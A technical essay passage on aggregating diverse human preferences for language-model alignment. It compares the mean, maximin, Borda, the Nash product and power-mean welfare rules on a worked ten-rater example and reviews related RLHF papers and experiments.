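A KL limit on how far the policy can move from the reference policy doesn't change the guarantee for Nash learning, but Bradley–Terry reward learning can do far worse under one. In one construction by Gölz and colleagues, most people like response c best and get a little utility from a and none from b, while a tiny minority likes only b. Nearly all the comparisons involve c. Because b beats c slightly more often than a does, b gets a higher reward than a, although a has much higher average utility. The reference policy almost never produces c, and the KL limit prevents training from changing that, so training moves the policy to b. The distortion in such cases grows exponentially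 with η, and it can be unbounded if developers sample pairs in a correlated way.

This construction works only when the responses people compare differ greatly from those the model tends to produce. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad the distortion can be when the two match. They point out that public leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, where users compare anonymous models, use the same Bradley–Terry formula. The top-ranked model could therefore be much less useful on average than one ranked below it.

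Brodkey and colleagues extend the guarantee for Nash learning to every group in a list at once. They also show that the worst case is too pessimistic for groups whose members largely agree. If nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite response, and the KL limit allows the policy to choose it, the group's distortion approaches 1.

Distortion is an odd way to judge ranking rules, because their main attraction is that they don't compare one person's utility with another's. Distortion is a ratio of average utilities, so it requires a common unit and a common zero. The calculation also gives everyone the same η, so it again treats consistent choices as a sign of high stakes. Someone who thinks utilities can't be compared can't use distortion to argue for Nash learning, and would have to defend it on the ground that it respects majorities. Distortion is useful mainly to a utilitarian who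 has only pairwise comparisons to work with.

### Using majorities to estimate the average

*The Sign Estimator* is meant for a utilitarian, and it starts from a flaw in the Bradley–Terry fit, which gives less weight to people with strong preferences. When the differences between responses' features follow a normal distribution, the fitted reward is proportional to a weighted average of people's utilities, and each person's weight is the typical variance of their choices. Someone who would almost always make the same choice when shown the same pair of responses has a variance near zero, and so almost no influence.

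The proposed sign estimator changes only the measure of error. The usual measure depends on how well the model predicts the size of the majority, while the sign estimator counts only whether the model ranks each pair as the rater did. The best reward function under the sign estimator's measure ranks every pair as the majority does, if any reward function can. When people's utilities are spread symmetrically around their average, the majority always prefers the response with the higher average utility, so the method recovers the correct order.

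The researchers tested the sign estimator on 200 simulated people, based on long interviews with real Americans, and 43,834 pairs of responses from Anthropic's helpfulness data. GPT-4o-mini estimated how likely each simulated person was to prefer each response. The angle between the learned weights and the true average weights fell from 63 degrees with the standard fit to 41 degrees with the sign estimator. The learned reward disagreed with the average utility on about 12% of pairs with the standard fit and 8% with the sign estimator. Sorting people into two groups and fitting a reward to each, much as MaxMin-RLHF does, also improved on the standard fit, but by less.

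These are useful gains for such a small change, and the simulated preferences were not perfectly symmetrical. But they were fairly similar, since two random people differed on average by only ten percentage points in how likely they were to prefer a given response. The method is least reliable when a minority has much more at stake than the majority. If the ten raters always choose the response they rate higher, the sign estimator ranks R above Q because six of them prefer R, even though the other four lose more in total than the six gain.

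## The Nash product and other rules that favour even gains

Ranking rules avoid comparing people by ignoring how much each of them gains or loses. The Nash product uses the amounts, but it needs no common unit for them. The designer chooses a zero point $d_k$ for each rater k, then scores a response by multiplying everyone's gains above it:

$$N(y)=\prod_{k=1}^{n}\bigl(u_k(y)-d_k\bigr)$$

Whichever response has the highest product also has the highest sum of logarithms,

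$$\sum_{k=1}^{n}\log\bigl(u_k(y)-d_k\bigr)$$

so the rule still adds something up over people. A logarithm climbs steeply near zero and flattens out above it. Raising a gain from 1 to 2 adds as much as raising one from 2 to 4, and two gains of 3 beat gains of 5 and 1 although both pairs total 6.

Suppose the zero point for all ten raters is −3, the bottom of the reward table. Q then gives everyone a gain of 3.5. R gives six raters 4 and four raters 2, and P gives nine raters 4 and rater 1 zero. The tenth root of each product, its geometric mean, is on the same scale as the gains. Q scores 3.5, R about 3.03 and P 0. P, the winner under the mean, comes last because rater 1's zero gain makes the whole product zero.

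### Nash's bargaining problem

The rule comes from *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), in which John Nash asked what two rational people should expect to get from cooperating when they could cooperate in several ways. Each person's utility function is inferred from their choices between gambles, so its zero and unit are arbitrary. Nash set each person's zero at the outcome in which they don't cooperate and left the units arbitrary.

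He then imposed three conditions on the solution. No available agreement may be better for both people. If the set of possible agreements looks the same from both sides, they must gain equally. And if the solution to a large set of agreements is also available in a smaller set inside it, it must be the solution there too. (This last condition concerns the choice from a set, so it differs from Arrow's independence condition despite their similar names.)

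To see why these lead to the product, we can choose each person's unit so that the agreement with the highest product gives both of them 1. No agreement can then have gains that total more than 2, because a gamble between it and (1, 1) would have a product above 1. All the agreements therefore fit inside a large square that is symmetric between the two people and has one edge along the line where the gains total 2. The first two conditions select (1, 1) from that square, and the third then selects it from the original set.

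Nash's example is a barter between Bill and Jack. In the best trade under Nash's rule, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, for a product of 60. If Bill kept the ball, which is worth 2 to him and 1 to Jack, the gains would be 14 and 4. The total would rise from 17 to 18, but the product would fall to 56. If all of Jack's numbers were tripled, the first trade would have the higher total as well as the higher product.

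Critics have long objected to the third condition. It implies, for instance, that ruling out every agreement in which Jack gains more than 5 does not weaken his position. Nash argued in its defence that two people who would settle on a bargain anyway should be willing to rule out others in advance. In *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives*, Nakamura (2025) shows that a weaker version of the condition, combined with standard ones, still leads to solutions of a similar form.

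In *The Nash Social Welfare Function* (1979), Mamoru Kaneko and Kenjiro Nakamura turned Nash's bargaining solution into a rule for ranking social states. They measured everyone's gains from a state that everyone would consider one of the worst imaginable, and derived the product rule from versions of the Pareto, anonymity, independence and continuity conditions. D'Aspremont and Gevers give a similar result for utilities that are all positive. If a ranking satisfies continuity, strong Pareto and anonymity, and doesn't change when each person's utilities are multiplied by a separate positive constant, it must rank by the product of utilities.

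With two people, the argument is much like the earlier one for the sum. Halving the second person's gains in (1, 4) and (2, 2) gives (1, 2) and (2, 1), which differ only in who gets what. By anonymity these are equally good, so (1, 4) and (2, 2) must be too, and both originals have a product of 4.

### A zero point instead of a common unit

Earlier, multiplying rater 1's numbers by five moved P from first to last under the mean. Under the Nash product, multiplying rater 1's gains by five doesn't change the order, so the designer doesn't need to know whether a step on the scale matters more to rater 1 than to rater 2.

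The zero point is a different matter. Adding a constant to one person's utilities never affects the ranking by the mean, but moving one person's zero point can reorder everything under the product. These are the geometric mean gains for the ten raters:

| Zero point | P | Q | R | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 for everyone | 0 | 3.50 | 3.03 | Q, R, P |
| −5 for everyone | 5.38 | 5.50 | 5.10 | Q, P, R |
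| −10 for everyone | 10.51 | 10.50 | 10.15 | P, Q, R |
| −100 for everyone | 100.59 | 100.50 | 100.20 | P, Q, R |
| −5 for rater 1, −3 for the rest | 3.73 | 3.66 | 3.16 | P, Q, R |

P overtakes Q once the common zero point falls below about −8.9. When zero is far enough below the scores, gains such as 97 and 101 are nearly equal, and the logarithm is almost a straight line between them. Subtracting 100 from the scores in the fourth row leaves 0.59, 0.50 and 0.20, almost exactly the three means. A designer can therefore use the same formula to get a result close to maximin's or close to the mean's by choosing where zero lies.

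The last row is more troubling, because lowering only rater 1's zero point by two moves P from last place to first. D'Aspremont and Gevers point out that allowing each person's utilities to be rescaled separately "retains implicitly" something comparable between people, because nobody may shift the origin. Under the rule, zero counts as the same kind of position for everyone, whatever it stands for.

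Moulin illustrates the problem in *Cardinal Welfarism* with a town laid out along one street, which has to decide where to put a public facility that each resident wants close by. He considers two zero points for a resident's utility, either a distance equal to the whole length of the street or the greatest distance the facility could be from that resident's home. Suppose two people live at the left end and one in the middle. With the first zero point, the product is highest when the facility is at the left end. With the second, it is highest a third of the way along, because the left end is now as bad as possible for the person in the middle and gives them a gain of zero. The sum of utilities favours the left end in both cases.

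Moulin also considers what people gain by misreporting. Someone who exaggerates the strength of all their preferences by the same factor has no influence on the product, whereas they could sway the sum. But claiming a higher zero point does help. Suppose the common zero is −3 and raters 1 to 6 want R to beat Q. If they all say that anything below −0.5 is worthless to them, R's product becomes 182 and Q's 150. (P drops out, since it leaves rater 1 below the new zero.)

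### What could count as zero in a conversation

The lowest rating category is the easiest choice of zero point, because no rating can fall below it. It also gives every rater a veto, much as maximin does, so a response scores zero whether one rater or all ten call it "not helpful, harmful". Placing the zero point slightly lower removes this tie, but the score then depends heavily on how much lower, which the ratings don't determine. P scores 2.83 with a zero point of −3.1 and 1.75 with one of −3.001.

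A refusal is closer to Nash's idea of no cooperation. Suppose again that all ten raters would call a polite refusal "not helpful, harmless", which puts the zero point at −1. Q then gives every rater a gain of 1.5. R gives raters 7 to 10 no gain, and P leaves rater 1 two points worse off than a refusal would. Q is the only response that is better than a refusal for every rater, which seems a good reason to choose it.

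Strictly, the rule doesn't rank P at all, because it covers only responses that give every rater a gain above zero. An implementation that doesn't check for negative gains could wrongly rank P above Q. If two of the ten raters reacted to P as rater 1 does, their gains of −2 would multiply to +4, and P's product would be 1,024 against Q's 58. Adding the check prevents the error, but the designer then needs another rule for questions on which every answer leaves somebody worse off than a refusal would. Always refusing such questions would be a poor policy for contested political topics.

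A developer could also measure gains from the answer that the model gave before this stage of training. Raters can judge that answer along with the others, and it corresponds to the status quo in d'Aspremont and Gevers's definition. But this baseline carries the old model's unevenness into the new one. Suppose the old answer scored −1.5 with Ann and −1 with Bob. One new response scores 1 with Ann and 0.5 with Bob, and another scores 0.5 with Ann and 1 with Bob. The first gives gains of 2.5 and 1.5, with a product of 3.75. The second gives each of them a gain of 2, with a product of 4. The rule therefore picks the second response, which favours Bob, whom the old model already served better.

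### From the mean to the minimum

The mean, the Nash product and maximin belong to one family. Write $g_k$ for rater k's gain above the zero point. The family scores a response by a power mean of the gains:

$$M_\varepsilon=\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}g_k^{\,1-\varepsilon}\right)^{1/(1-\varepsilon)}$$

The number ε measures aversion to inequality. The formula gives the ordinary mean when ε is 0, approaches the geometric mean as ε approaches 1, and approaches the smallest gain as ε grows without limit. The economist Anthony Atkinson popularised this family of formulas in 1970 as a way to measure income inequality.

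Moulin reaches it by adding two conditions to generalised utilitarianism, which ranks options by a sum of some function of each person's utility. The first is that multiplying everyone's utilities by the same positive number does not change the ranking. If all utilities are positive, the function must then be a power or the logarithm. The second, the Pigou–Dalton principle, excludes rules that favour inequality. It requires that moving utility from a better-off person to a worse-off one never makes things worse, provided their total stays the same and the gap between them does not widen.

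With the zero point at −3, a little aversion to inequality changes the winner. Q overtakes P when ε passes about 0.21, and R overtakes P at about 0.58. With the zero point at −10, Q doesn't overtake P until ε reaches about 1.14. A value of ε is therefore hard to interpret unless the designer also specifies the zero point.

The economist Serge-Christophe Kolm studied an alternative that needs no zero point, the exponential family described earlier, which ranges between the mean and maximin. Adding the same amount to everyone's utilities doesn't change its ranking, but doubling them can, so the designer has to choose a unit instead of a zero point.

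Members of the power family need different comparisons between raters:

| Rule | Changes that leave its ranking alone | What must be comparable |
|---|---|---|
| mean (ε = 0) | a separate constant for each rater, one multiplier for all | the size of gains |
| Nash product (ε = 1) | a separate multiplier for each rater's gains | the zero point |
| any other positive ε | one multiplier for everyone's gains | both |
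| maximin (ε without limit) | one increasing function for everyone | who is worse off |

Moulin describes the product as a sensible compromise between the sum and equality, but its information requirements aren't halfway between theirs. An ε of 0.5 requires both a common unit and a common zero, while the product, where ε is exactly 1, doesn't require a common unit.

### Priority for the badly off, or a fair bargain

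Prioritarians hold that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. The logarithm gives one version of this view, in which a small benefit is weighted in inverse proportion to the recipient's gain so far. With the zero point at −3, a small improvement counts twice as much for someone at "not helpful, harmless" as for someone at "helpful, harmless".

But a prioritarian has to know who is worse off and by how much, so it is no advantage that the product doesn't depend on each rater's units. If rater 1 really has five times as much at stake as the others, a prioritarian wants that to count, and the Nash product cancels it out. The rate at which the weight falls also has no obvious justification, since a prioritarian could equally well choose an ε of 0.5 or 2.

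On the bargaining view, each person's gain is measured from what they would have without an agreement, and the product picks a fair division of what cooperation adds. This requires no judgement about who is worse off, and it explains why the units cancel and why the logarithm is the right function. But someone who would be very badly off without an agreement gains a lot under almost any agreement, so the product gives less weight to improving their outcome further, which a prioritarian should find hard to accept.

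In the table of zero points, lowering rater 1's zero from −3 to −5 could mean that rater 1 has no doctor to ask and would be in serious trouble without an answer. With the lower zero, the product is highest for P, the response that rater 1 found useless and harmful. A prioritarian who learned that rater 1 was worse off than the others would have more reason to reject P.

Raters also don't bargain. Nash assumed equally skilled negotiators who know each other's preferences and can refuse to cooperate, while a paid rater can't hold out for a better response. Bargaining describes users somewhat better, since they can stop using a product, but then those with good alternatives would get more influence over the model than those without. The prioritarian reading seems better for judging a model's answers. If so, a designer who uses the Nash product still has to compare people's welfare.

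### Combining raters in training

In *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024) study how to train one policy for several parties with different preferences, combining the parties' rewards by the sum, the Nash product or the minimum. The dataset must record which party made each comparison. Their method learns a separate reward for each party, built on a small set of shared features, and then optimises a deliberately pessimistic estimate of the chosen welfare score. Their theorems bound how far the resulting policy can fall short of the best one, given the amount and coverage of the data.

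Their motivating example has two equally large parties and three options. The first party values A, B and C at 1, 0.5 and 0, and the second values them at 0, 0.5 and 1. Pooled comparisons are evenly split on every pair, so a single reward can't identify B as a compromise. With a separate reward for each party, the product of the two rewards is 0.25 for B and 0 for A and C. Their sum is 1 for all three options, so identifying B takes both separate rewards and a rule that favours even gains.

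The example depends on the zero points too. Adding 1 to all of the first party's rewards leaves its choices between options unchanged, but the products become 0 for A, 0.75 for B and 1 for C. The rule now picks C, the first party's least favourite option. The comparisons can't determine the zero points, so someone has to set them using other information.

An older paper, *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022), tested several rules from this family on the same task, using a model that writes statements meant to win broad agreement. The system predicts how much each group member will agree with several candidate statements, then chooses among them with a welfare rule. One parameter moves the rule from the mean through the product to the minimum. The researchers expected the candidates chosen by the mean to have the highest average agreement,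 but found no clear difference between the rules. They suggest that choosing by the mean already raised the lowest agreement scores, so all the rules favoured similar candidates. That explanation is plausible for statements designed to please everyone, but the result is weak evidence about a choice like the one between P and Q, where somebody finds the most popular answer harmful.

### Combining qualities, or a user and a model

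Other methods apply the same mathematics to different qualities of one response. Here there are no people to compare, and the zero point is a standard of acceptable quality. In *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025) object that adding a helpfulness reward to a harmlessness reward lets a very helpful answer make up for being dangerous. They transform the rewards before adding them, using an idea from economics that each extra unit of a good is worth less than the one before. With the settings that worked best in their search, the transformed reward is

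$$f(r)=\begin{cases}\log(1+r) & \text{if } r>0\\ 2r & \text{if } r\le 0\end{cases}$$

They applied it only to the harmlessness reward, leaving the helpfulness reward unchanged. They trained Gemma 2B, a small Google model, on Anthropic's comparison data. A larger Gemma model compared its answers with those of a version trained on the plain sum. Excluding ties, the judge found the new version more harmless 75% of the time and more helpful 52% of the time. More than half of the harmlessness comparisons were ties.

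The tests of each part separately are harder to interpret:

| Reward for harmlessness | Wins on harmlessness | Ties | Wins on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| logarithm above zero, double penalty below | 75% | 55% | 52% |
| logarithm only | 88% | 82% | 7% |
| double penalty only | 65% | 52% | 60% |

The version with only the logarithm often avoided the question. This is surprising because its formula never rewards extra harmlessness more than the plain sum does, so the model should have had less reason to be evasive. The penalty alone improved on the plain sum in both respects, which casts doubt on how much the logarithm contributes. Training a model this small may also be erratic.

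In a later workshop version, Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2026) write that the transformation suits any collection of reward functions. Applying it to the ten raters' numbers and averaging the results gives Q 0.41, P 0.02 and R −0.38. Because the penalty below zero is linear, rater 1's rating lowers P's score but doesn't rule P out. However, the designer again needs the raters' numbers to be in a common unit.

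*GTAlign* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the user's welfare by the language model's and takes the square root, so the result is zero if either is zero. User welfare is half answer quality and half a score for short, quick responses. The model's "welfare" consists of answer quality, response length, and whether the model follows a prescribed format for reasoning about the interaction as a game. These are the designers' aims for the model, so the product balances two sets of scores rather than dividing gains between two beings with interests.

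They trained Qwen2.5-3B, another small model, once on the product and once on an equally weighted sum. Each "average" column below gives the mean of the two scores beside it.

| Test set | Sum: user | Sum: model | Sum: average | Product: user | Product: model | Product: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mathematics | 0.29 | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| writing | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
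| ambiguous questions | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| safety | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.72 |

The model trained on the product did better for the user on the first three sets and about the same on the fourth. But it also had a higher average on all four, even though the other model was trained to maximise that average. If training on the sum had found the best policy, no other policy could have had a higher average. So at least part of the improvement must come from the product being easier to optimise in this experiment, or from chance, rather than from its preference for even gains. Human judges also rated the product-trained model above earlier versions, at 4.15 out of 5 against 3.73 for the supervised one, but Zhu and colleagues left the model trained on the sum out of that comparison.

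*S2T-RLHF* (2026) uses Nash's formula in a method that divides the credit for a response's reward among parts of the response. None of these three methods required deciding whether rater 1's loss should outweigh nine other people's gains.

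## How the choice of rule changes the trained policy

Training uses the scores in the same way whichever rule produces them. The best policy under the KL penalty gives each response a probability proportional to its reference probability times $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the score the rule assigns.

Suppose the reference policy produces P, Q and R equally often, beta is 0.1, and each rule's score serves directly as the reward.

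| Rule | Reward of P | Reward of Q | Reward of R | Share of P | Share of Q | Share of R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mean | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 72% | 27% | 1% |
| maximin | −3 | 0.5 | −1 | 0% | practically 100% | 0% |
| Borda score | 0.775 | 0.25 | 0.475 | 95% | 0.5% | 5% |
| mean log gain, zero point −3 | minus infinity | 1.25 | 1.11 | 0% | 81% | 19% |

The policy trained on the mean gives rater 1 a useless and harmful answer 72% of the time, and the policy trained on Borda scores does so 95% of the time. The other two policies never or almost never do. With ten raters and beta at 0.1, dividing by beta cancels the averaging of the logarithms, so the last row's odds of Q against R equal the ratio of their Nash products, 275,855 to 65,536.

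The shares also depend on the reference policy. The mean multiplies P's odds against Q by about 2.7, so if the reference policy produced Q three times as often as P, Q would still be slightly more common after training. Maximin multiplies Q's odds against R by more than three million, so Q would be more common than R after training under almost any reference policy.

### One beta, several scales

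Part of the difference between these rows comes from the scale of the scores rather than from the welfare assumptions. Borda scores lie between 0 and 1, so with beta at 0.1 they can change the odds between two responses by a factor of at most about 22,000 (e¹⁰). Maximin scores from the reward table can differ by 4, which allows a factor of e⁴⁰. The same beta therefore constrains the Borda policy much more than the maximin policy.

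The same rule can produce rewards on different scales, and the scale affects the trained policy. The Bradley–Terry fit to the ten raters' choices ranks responses in the same order as Borda, but it puts P about 0.92 ahead of R, compared with 0.3 for the Borda scores. Training on the fitted reward instead of the Borda scores raises P's share from 95% to 99.99%. Doubling every number in the reward table does not change the mean's ranking, but it raises P's share from 72% to 88% unless the designer also doubles beta.

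The Nash product has a less obvious version of this problem. Moving the zero point from −3 to −10 puts P first, as the last section showed, but it also brings the logarithms closer together. The trained policy then gives P 37% of the time, Q 37% and R 26%, so it barely differs from the reference policy.

A designer can make the comparison fairer by choosing a separate beta for each rule so that all the policies have the same KL divergence from the reference policy. The table shows the other policies at 0.45, the divergence of the policy trained with the mean.

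| Rule | Beta | Share of P | Share of Q | Share of R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mean | 0.10 | 72% | 27% | 1% |
| maximin | 1.13 | 3% | 76% | 20% |
| Borda score | 0.19 | 78% | 5% | 17% |
| mean log gain, zero point −3 | 0.23 | 0% | 65% | 35% |

The rules still favour different responses, but the differences are smaller, and maximin no longer completely rules out P. An experiment that compares rules at a single beta partly measures how strongly each reward shifts the policy.

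Under any rule, a small beta also exaggerates differences in reward. With beta at 0.02, the policy trained on the mean reward gives P 99.3% of the time, although P's mean is only 0.1 above Q's. Halpern and colleagues call this narrowing preference collapse. It can happen even when the reward supports a broader range of responses, and it can amplify a majority's views.

### Judging each response or the whole policy

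So far each rule has scored responses one at a time. But the trained model is a lottery over responses, and a designer could apply the rule to what each rater can expect from that lottery. Rater k's expected rating is

$$U_k(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\,u_k(y)$$

For the mean, the two approaches give the same answer, because the order of the sums doesn't matter:

$$\frac1n\sum_k\sum_y\pi(y)\,u_k(y)=\sum_y\pi(y)\,\frac1n\sum_k u_k(y)$$

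Most other rules aren't linear, and for them the two can differ. Take the Nash product with the zero point at −3 and no KL penalty. Response by response, it picks Q every time. Now apply it to expected gains. If the policy gives P with probability p and Q otherwise, rater 1 expects a gain of 3.5(1 − p) and each of the others expects 3.5 + 0.5p. The product is

$$3.5\,(1-p)\,(3.5+0.5p)^9$$

which is highest at p = 0.2. Including R only lowers it, so the best policy gives Q 80% of the time and P 20%.

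When P is scored alone, its product is zero because rater 1 gains nothing from it. In a mixture, rater 1's expected gain stays above zero as long as Q sometimes appears, so rater 1 can no longer veto P. The mixture raises the geometric mean of the gains only from 3.50 to 3.51, but one answer in five is now useless and harmful to rater 1.

The same thing happens when the zero point is the value of a refusal, −1. The rule can't rank P when applied to each response separately, but applying it to expected gains produces a policy that gives P about 9% of the time.

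In the ten-rater example, maximin chooses Q whether it is applied to single responses or to expected rewards, because no mixture of responses improves on Q for everyone. The two versions can differ in other cases. In the two-party example from Zhong and colleagues, B is worth 0.5 to both parties, while A is worth 1 to one party and 0 to the other, and C is the reverse. If B were worth only 0.4 to each party, maximin over single responses would still choose B, but maximin over expected rewards would choose an even lottery between A and C, which gives each party 0.5 on average. At the original value of 0.5, the lottery ties with B, so B is the unique maximin choice only if the rule is applied to single responses.

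The effect of a floor also depends on whether it applies to each rating or to each rater's *expected* rating. A floor of −1 on every rating excludes P. If the floor applies to expected ratings instead, and the mean decides among the policies that meet it, the policy can give P 43% of the time and Q 57%, which puts rater 1's expected rating at exactly −1.

These alternatives are easy to confuse in published methods. MaxMin-RLHF takes the minimum over groups' expected rewards, so it evaluates the policy as a whole. The method in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) first combines everyone's rewards for a response into one number, then trains on that number's expected value. With the minimum as the combining rule, this method would pick B in the altered example, while taking the minimum of the parties' expected rewards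 would pick the lottery.

Judging the policy also requires more data, because histograms of ratings for each response don't show a single rater's expected rating across responses. Suppose two responses each get nine ratings of 1 and one of −3, and the policy gives each response half the time. If the same rater is dissatisfied with both, that rater's expected rating is −3. If a different rater is dissatisfied with each, those two raters each have an expected rating of −1. The histograms are the same in both cases, so DPRM's vote shares can't support any of the lottery-level rules except the mean, which doesn't depend on who gave which rating.

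### Diamond's objection

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond discussed this distinction in a comment on Harsanyi's 1955 paper. To put his example in terms of responses, suppose Ann gets a utility of 1 from response A and 0 from response C, and Bob gets the reverse. One policy always gives A, and another tosses a coin between A and C. The total expected utility is 1 under both, so a utilitarian who weights Ann and Bob equally must be indifferent. Diamond thought the coin toss was better because it gives Bob a fair chance. He accepted Harsanyi's conditions on preferences between gambles for an individual, but not for society.

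Diamond's objection to Harsanyi's theorem differs from the egalitarian one. The egalitarian wants Ann and Bob to end up equally well off, while Diamond wants them to have equal prospects even though one of them is bound to lose. The forum commenter's paperclips and staples case, described earlier, has the same structure as Diamond's example.

Defenders of Harsanyi reply that the coin must land somewhere, and when it does, one person has 1 and the other has 0, just as before. If it matters to Bob that he lost a fair toss and wasn't simply passed over, then "losing after a fair toss" is a better outcome for him and should have a higher utility. Once the utilities include this, the sum favours the toss too. They also point to an apparent inconsistency. Someone who prefers a toss to giving A for certain seems to have the same reason to toss again as soon as the coin has come up A. (A supporter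 of Diamond can answer that Bob has already had his chance.)

The first reply defends the theorem well, but it doesn't help much with a reward table. A rater who judges one response doesn't know how the model chose it, so the rating can't reflect whether the procedure was fair. A designer who cares about fair chances would have to account for them at the level of the policy.

Ordinary training may produce something like Diamond's coin toss by accident. If A and C have equal rewards and the reference policy produces them equally often, the KL penalty keeps the split even, but only because it keeps the trained policy near the reference policy. If A's reward is higher by 0.5 and beta is 0.1, Bob's chance falls to less than 1%. If the developer also sets the model to always give its most probable response, the choice is no longer random.

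Lotteries seem most defensible when the same people return often and the stakes are modest. If Ann likes long answers and Bob likes short ones, a policy that picks between the two with equal chance will, over many questions, give each of them what they want about half the time. But someone who asks once about the dose of a medicine gets only one draw, and a high expected gain doesn't make a 20% chance of a harmful answer acceptable.

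### Several rules on the same data

Few experiments compare the rules directly. *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, described in the last section, found no clear difference between the mean, the product and the minimum. It used each rule to choose from 16 statements that a language model had written on a political question for a small group of British participants. Since the rules only reranked finished statements, there was no KL penalty, and differences in scale between the rules didn't matter.

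The researchers measured the chosen statements by all three standards, using participants' real ratings on a seven-point scale. In the only comparison that differed from chance, statements chosen using the mean had better minimum ratings than those chosen using the minimum, the opposite of the expected result.

Prediction error may have contributed, because the minimum depends on a single person's predicted score. The task also made agreement fairly easy. Groups of three to five people disagreed internally on only about half of the questions. In 41% of rounds on those questions, the system using the mean still wrote something every member at least somewhat agreed with, compared with 32% for the same model without the final selection.

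Park and colleagues trained summarising models with five settings of the exponential family described earlier, from the minimum through the mean to the maximum. The three rewards they combined scored a summary's accuracy, coverage and coherence, so the experiment tested trade-offs between qualities rather than between people. They present the results as sample summaries, which can illustrate the rules but can't show how often different rules produce different summaries.

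The best recent evidence comes from Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*. They took real people's pairwise choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language model responses, and estimated each person's utility as a weighted sum of features of the options. The language model data came from 2,387 annotators. They then calculated what each person could expect from several policies, using

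$$U_k=\mathbb{E}_z\!\left[\Delta_k(z)\left(p(z)-\tfrac12\right)\right]$$

where z is a pair of options, Δₖ(z) is how much more person k values the first one, and p(z) is the policy's chance of choosing it. A policy that chooses at random gives everyone zero. Because a person's expected welfare is linear in the policy's choice probabilities, finding the policy with the highest average, with or without a floor, becomes a linear optimisation problem.

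A random dictatorship policy picks a person at random and does what that person would want. Nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences under this policy. The table shows how much average welfare it loses compared with the policy that maximises the average.

| Choices about | Average majority margin | Welfare lost |
|---|---|---|
| kidney allocation | 0.66 | 15.7% |
| language model responses | 0.60 | 26.0% |
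| food donations | 0.52 | 31.0% |
| trolley problems | 0.41 | 41.8% |

The loss is larger where majorities are narrower. In theory it has no upper limit, because a small group might care intensely about something that nearly everyone else mildly opposes, but that pattern didn't generally arise in these four datasets. Welfare also varied least between people under the random dictatorship when individual choices were nearly deterministic.

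For the language model responses, the average-maximising policy, ordinary RLHF and the random dictatorship all left some annotators worse off than a policy that chose at random. A floor on expected welfare prevented this but lowered the average, and most of that reduction was due to a small number of annotators who would otherwise have fallen below the floor. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that such a floor works like a weighted average with extra weight on the people it protects. In the ten-rater example, the floor of −1 on expected ratings is equivalent to giving rater 1 a weight 9/7 times everyone else's. At that weight, P and Q tie under the weighted mean, which is why the policy mixes them.

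They also find that, if the training and deployment questions match, ordinary RLHF fitted to pooled choices gives each person the same expected welfare as picking a rater at random for each question and following that rater's choice. Pooling therefore behaves like a lottery among raters, although it looks like a way of finding one shared preference. This result applies to a model that reproduces the fitted choice probabilities, but training with a small beta makes those probabilities more extreme. Raters choose R over Q 60% of the time, but a policy trained with a beta of 0.1 chooses R 98% of the time.

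The percentages in the table depend on how the researchers measured utility and compared it across people. They fitted the Bradley–Terry formula to each person's choices, which gives more weight to people who choose consistently, and they treated random choice as everyone's zero point.

Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, apply welfare rules at an earlier stage, when developers decide whose preferences to collect. A language model can guess people's choices cheaply, but it guesses worse for some people than for others. Ding and colleagues define a person's utility as the accuracy of that person's labels, from 0 to 1, and spend a limited budget of real labels where they add most to a weighted power sum of these utilities. The value of one more label is approximately

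$$(\text{expected gain in accuracy})\times w_k\times(U_k+0.5)^{\rho-1}$$

where wₖ is a weight chosen by the designer. With ρ at 1, the rule maximises the weighted mean. With ρ at −5, the same gain counts about 2.5 times as much for someone whose accuracy is 0.7 as for someone at 0.9.

The tests mainly used synthetic preferences for simulated people. With ρ at −5, double weight on a randomly chosen tenth of the population, and real labels for 20% of the comparisons, the trained policies closed 75% to 86% of the average gap in preference prediction accuracy between training entirely on guesses and training entirely on real labels. The choice of ρ and the weights also changed who benefited. But predicting preferences accurately doesn't guarantee welfare, since a developer could know rater 1's preferences perfectly and still train a policy that gives rater 1 P most of the time.

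### When the choice makes no difference

Nobody seems to have published a count of how often the mean, maximin, Borda and the Nash product pick different responses to the same prompts, but the rate at which raters disagree sets an upper limit. If at least one rater prefers the first of two responses and none prefers the second, the first wins under all these rules, apart from ties under maximin or ties built into the reward table. So when a model chooses between two responses like those in Zhang and colleagues' datasets, the rules can disagree in at most 39% of cases in one dataset and 24% in the other. The true rates are probably far lower, since many conflicts between raters won't change which response wins.

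The limit is higher when there are more candidates. With 16 responses instead of two, the response with the best mean is more likely to differ from the one with the best minimum. But a larger pool is also more likely to contain something that nearly everyone likes, as the statements about political questions show. If the pool for the ten raters included a response that all of them called "helpful, harmless", every rule would choose it, though maximin, Borda and the others might still rank different responses second.

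In Srewa and colleagues' experiment with survey answers, by contrast, the groups gave different answers to the same multiple-choice question, no response could match them all, and the choice of weights mattered. When raters disagree about matters such as length, a writer can often find a middle course, as with the political statements, but there is less room for one when they disagree about whether to answer at all.

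### Training more than one policy

A developer can also avoid choosing one compromise, for example by training a separate reward for each rater or group and keeping them all as an ensemble. Halpern and colleagues describe a version that needs no predefined groups. It searches for a small set of rewards that together reproduce the observed split in people's preferences, so if 60% of people prefer R to Q, about 60% of the ensemble scores R higher. The developer can then show users several answers, write a consensus statement, match each user to a reward, or pick one of the resulting policies at random for each answer.

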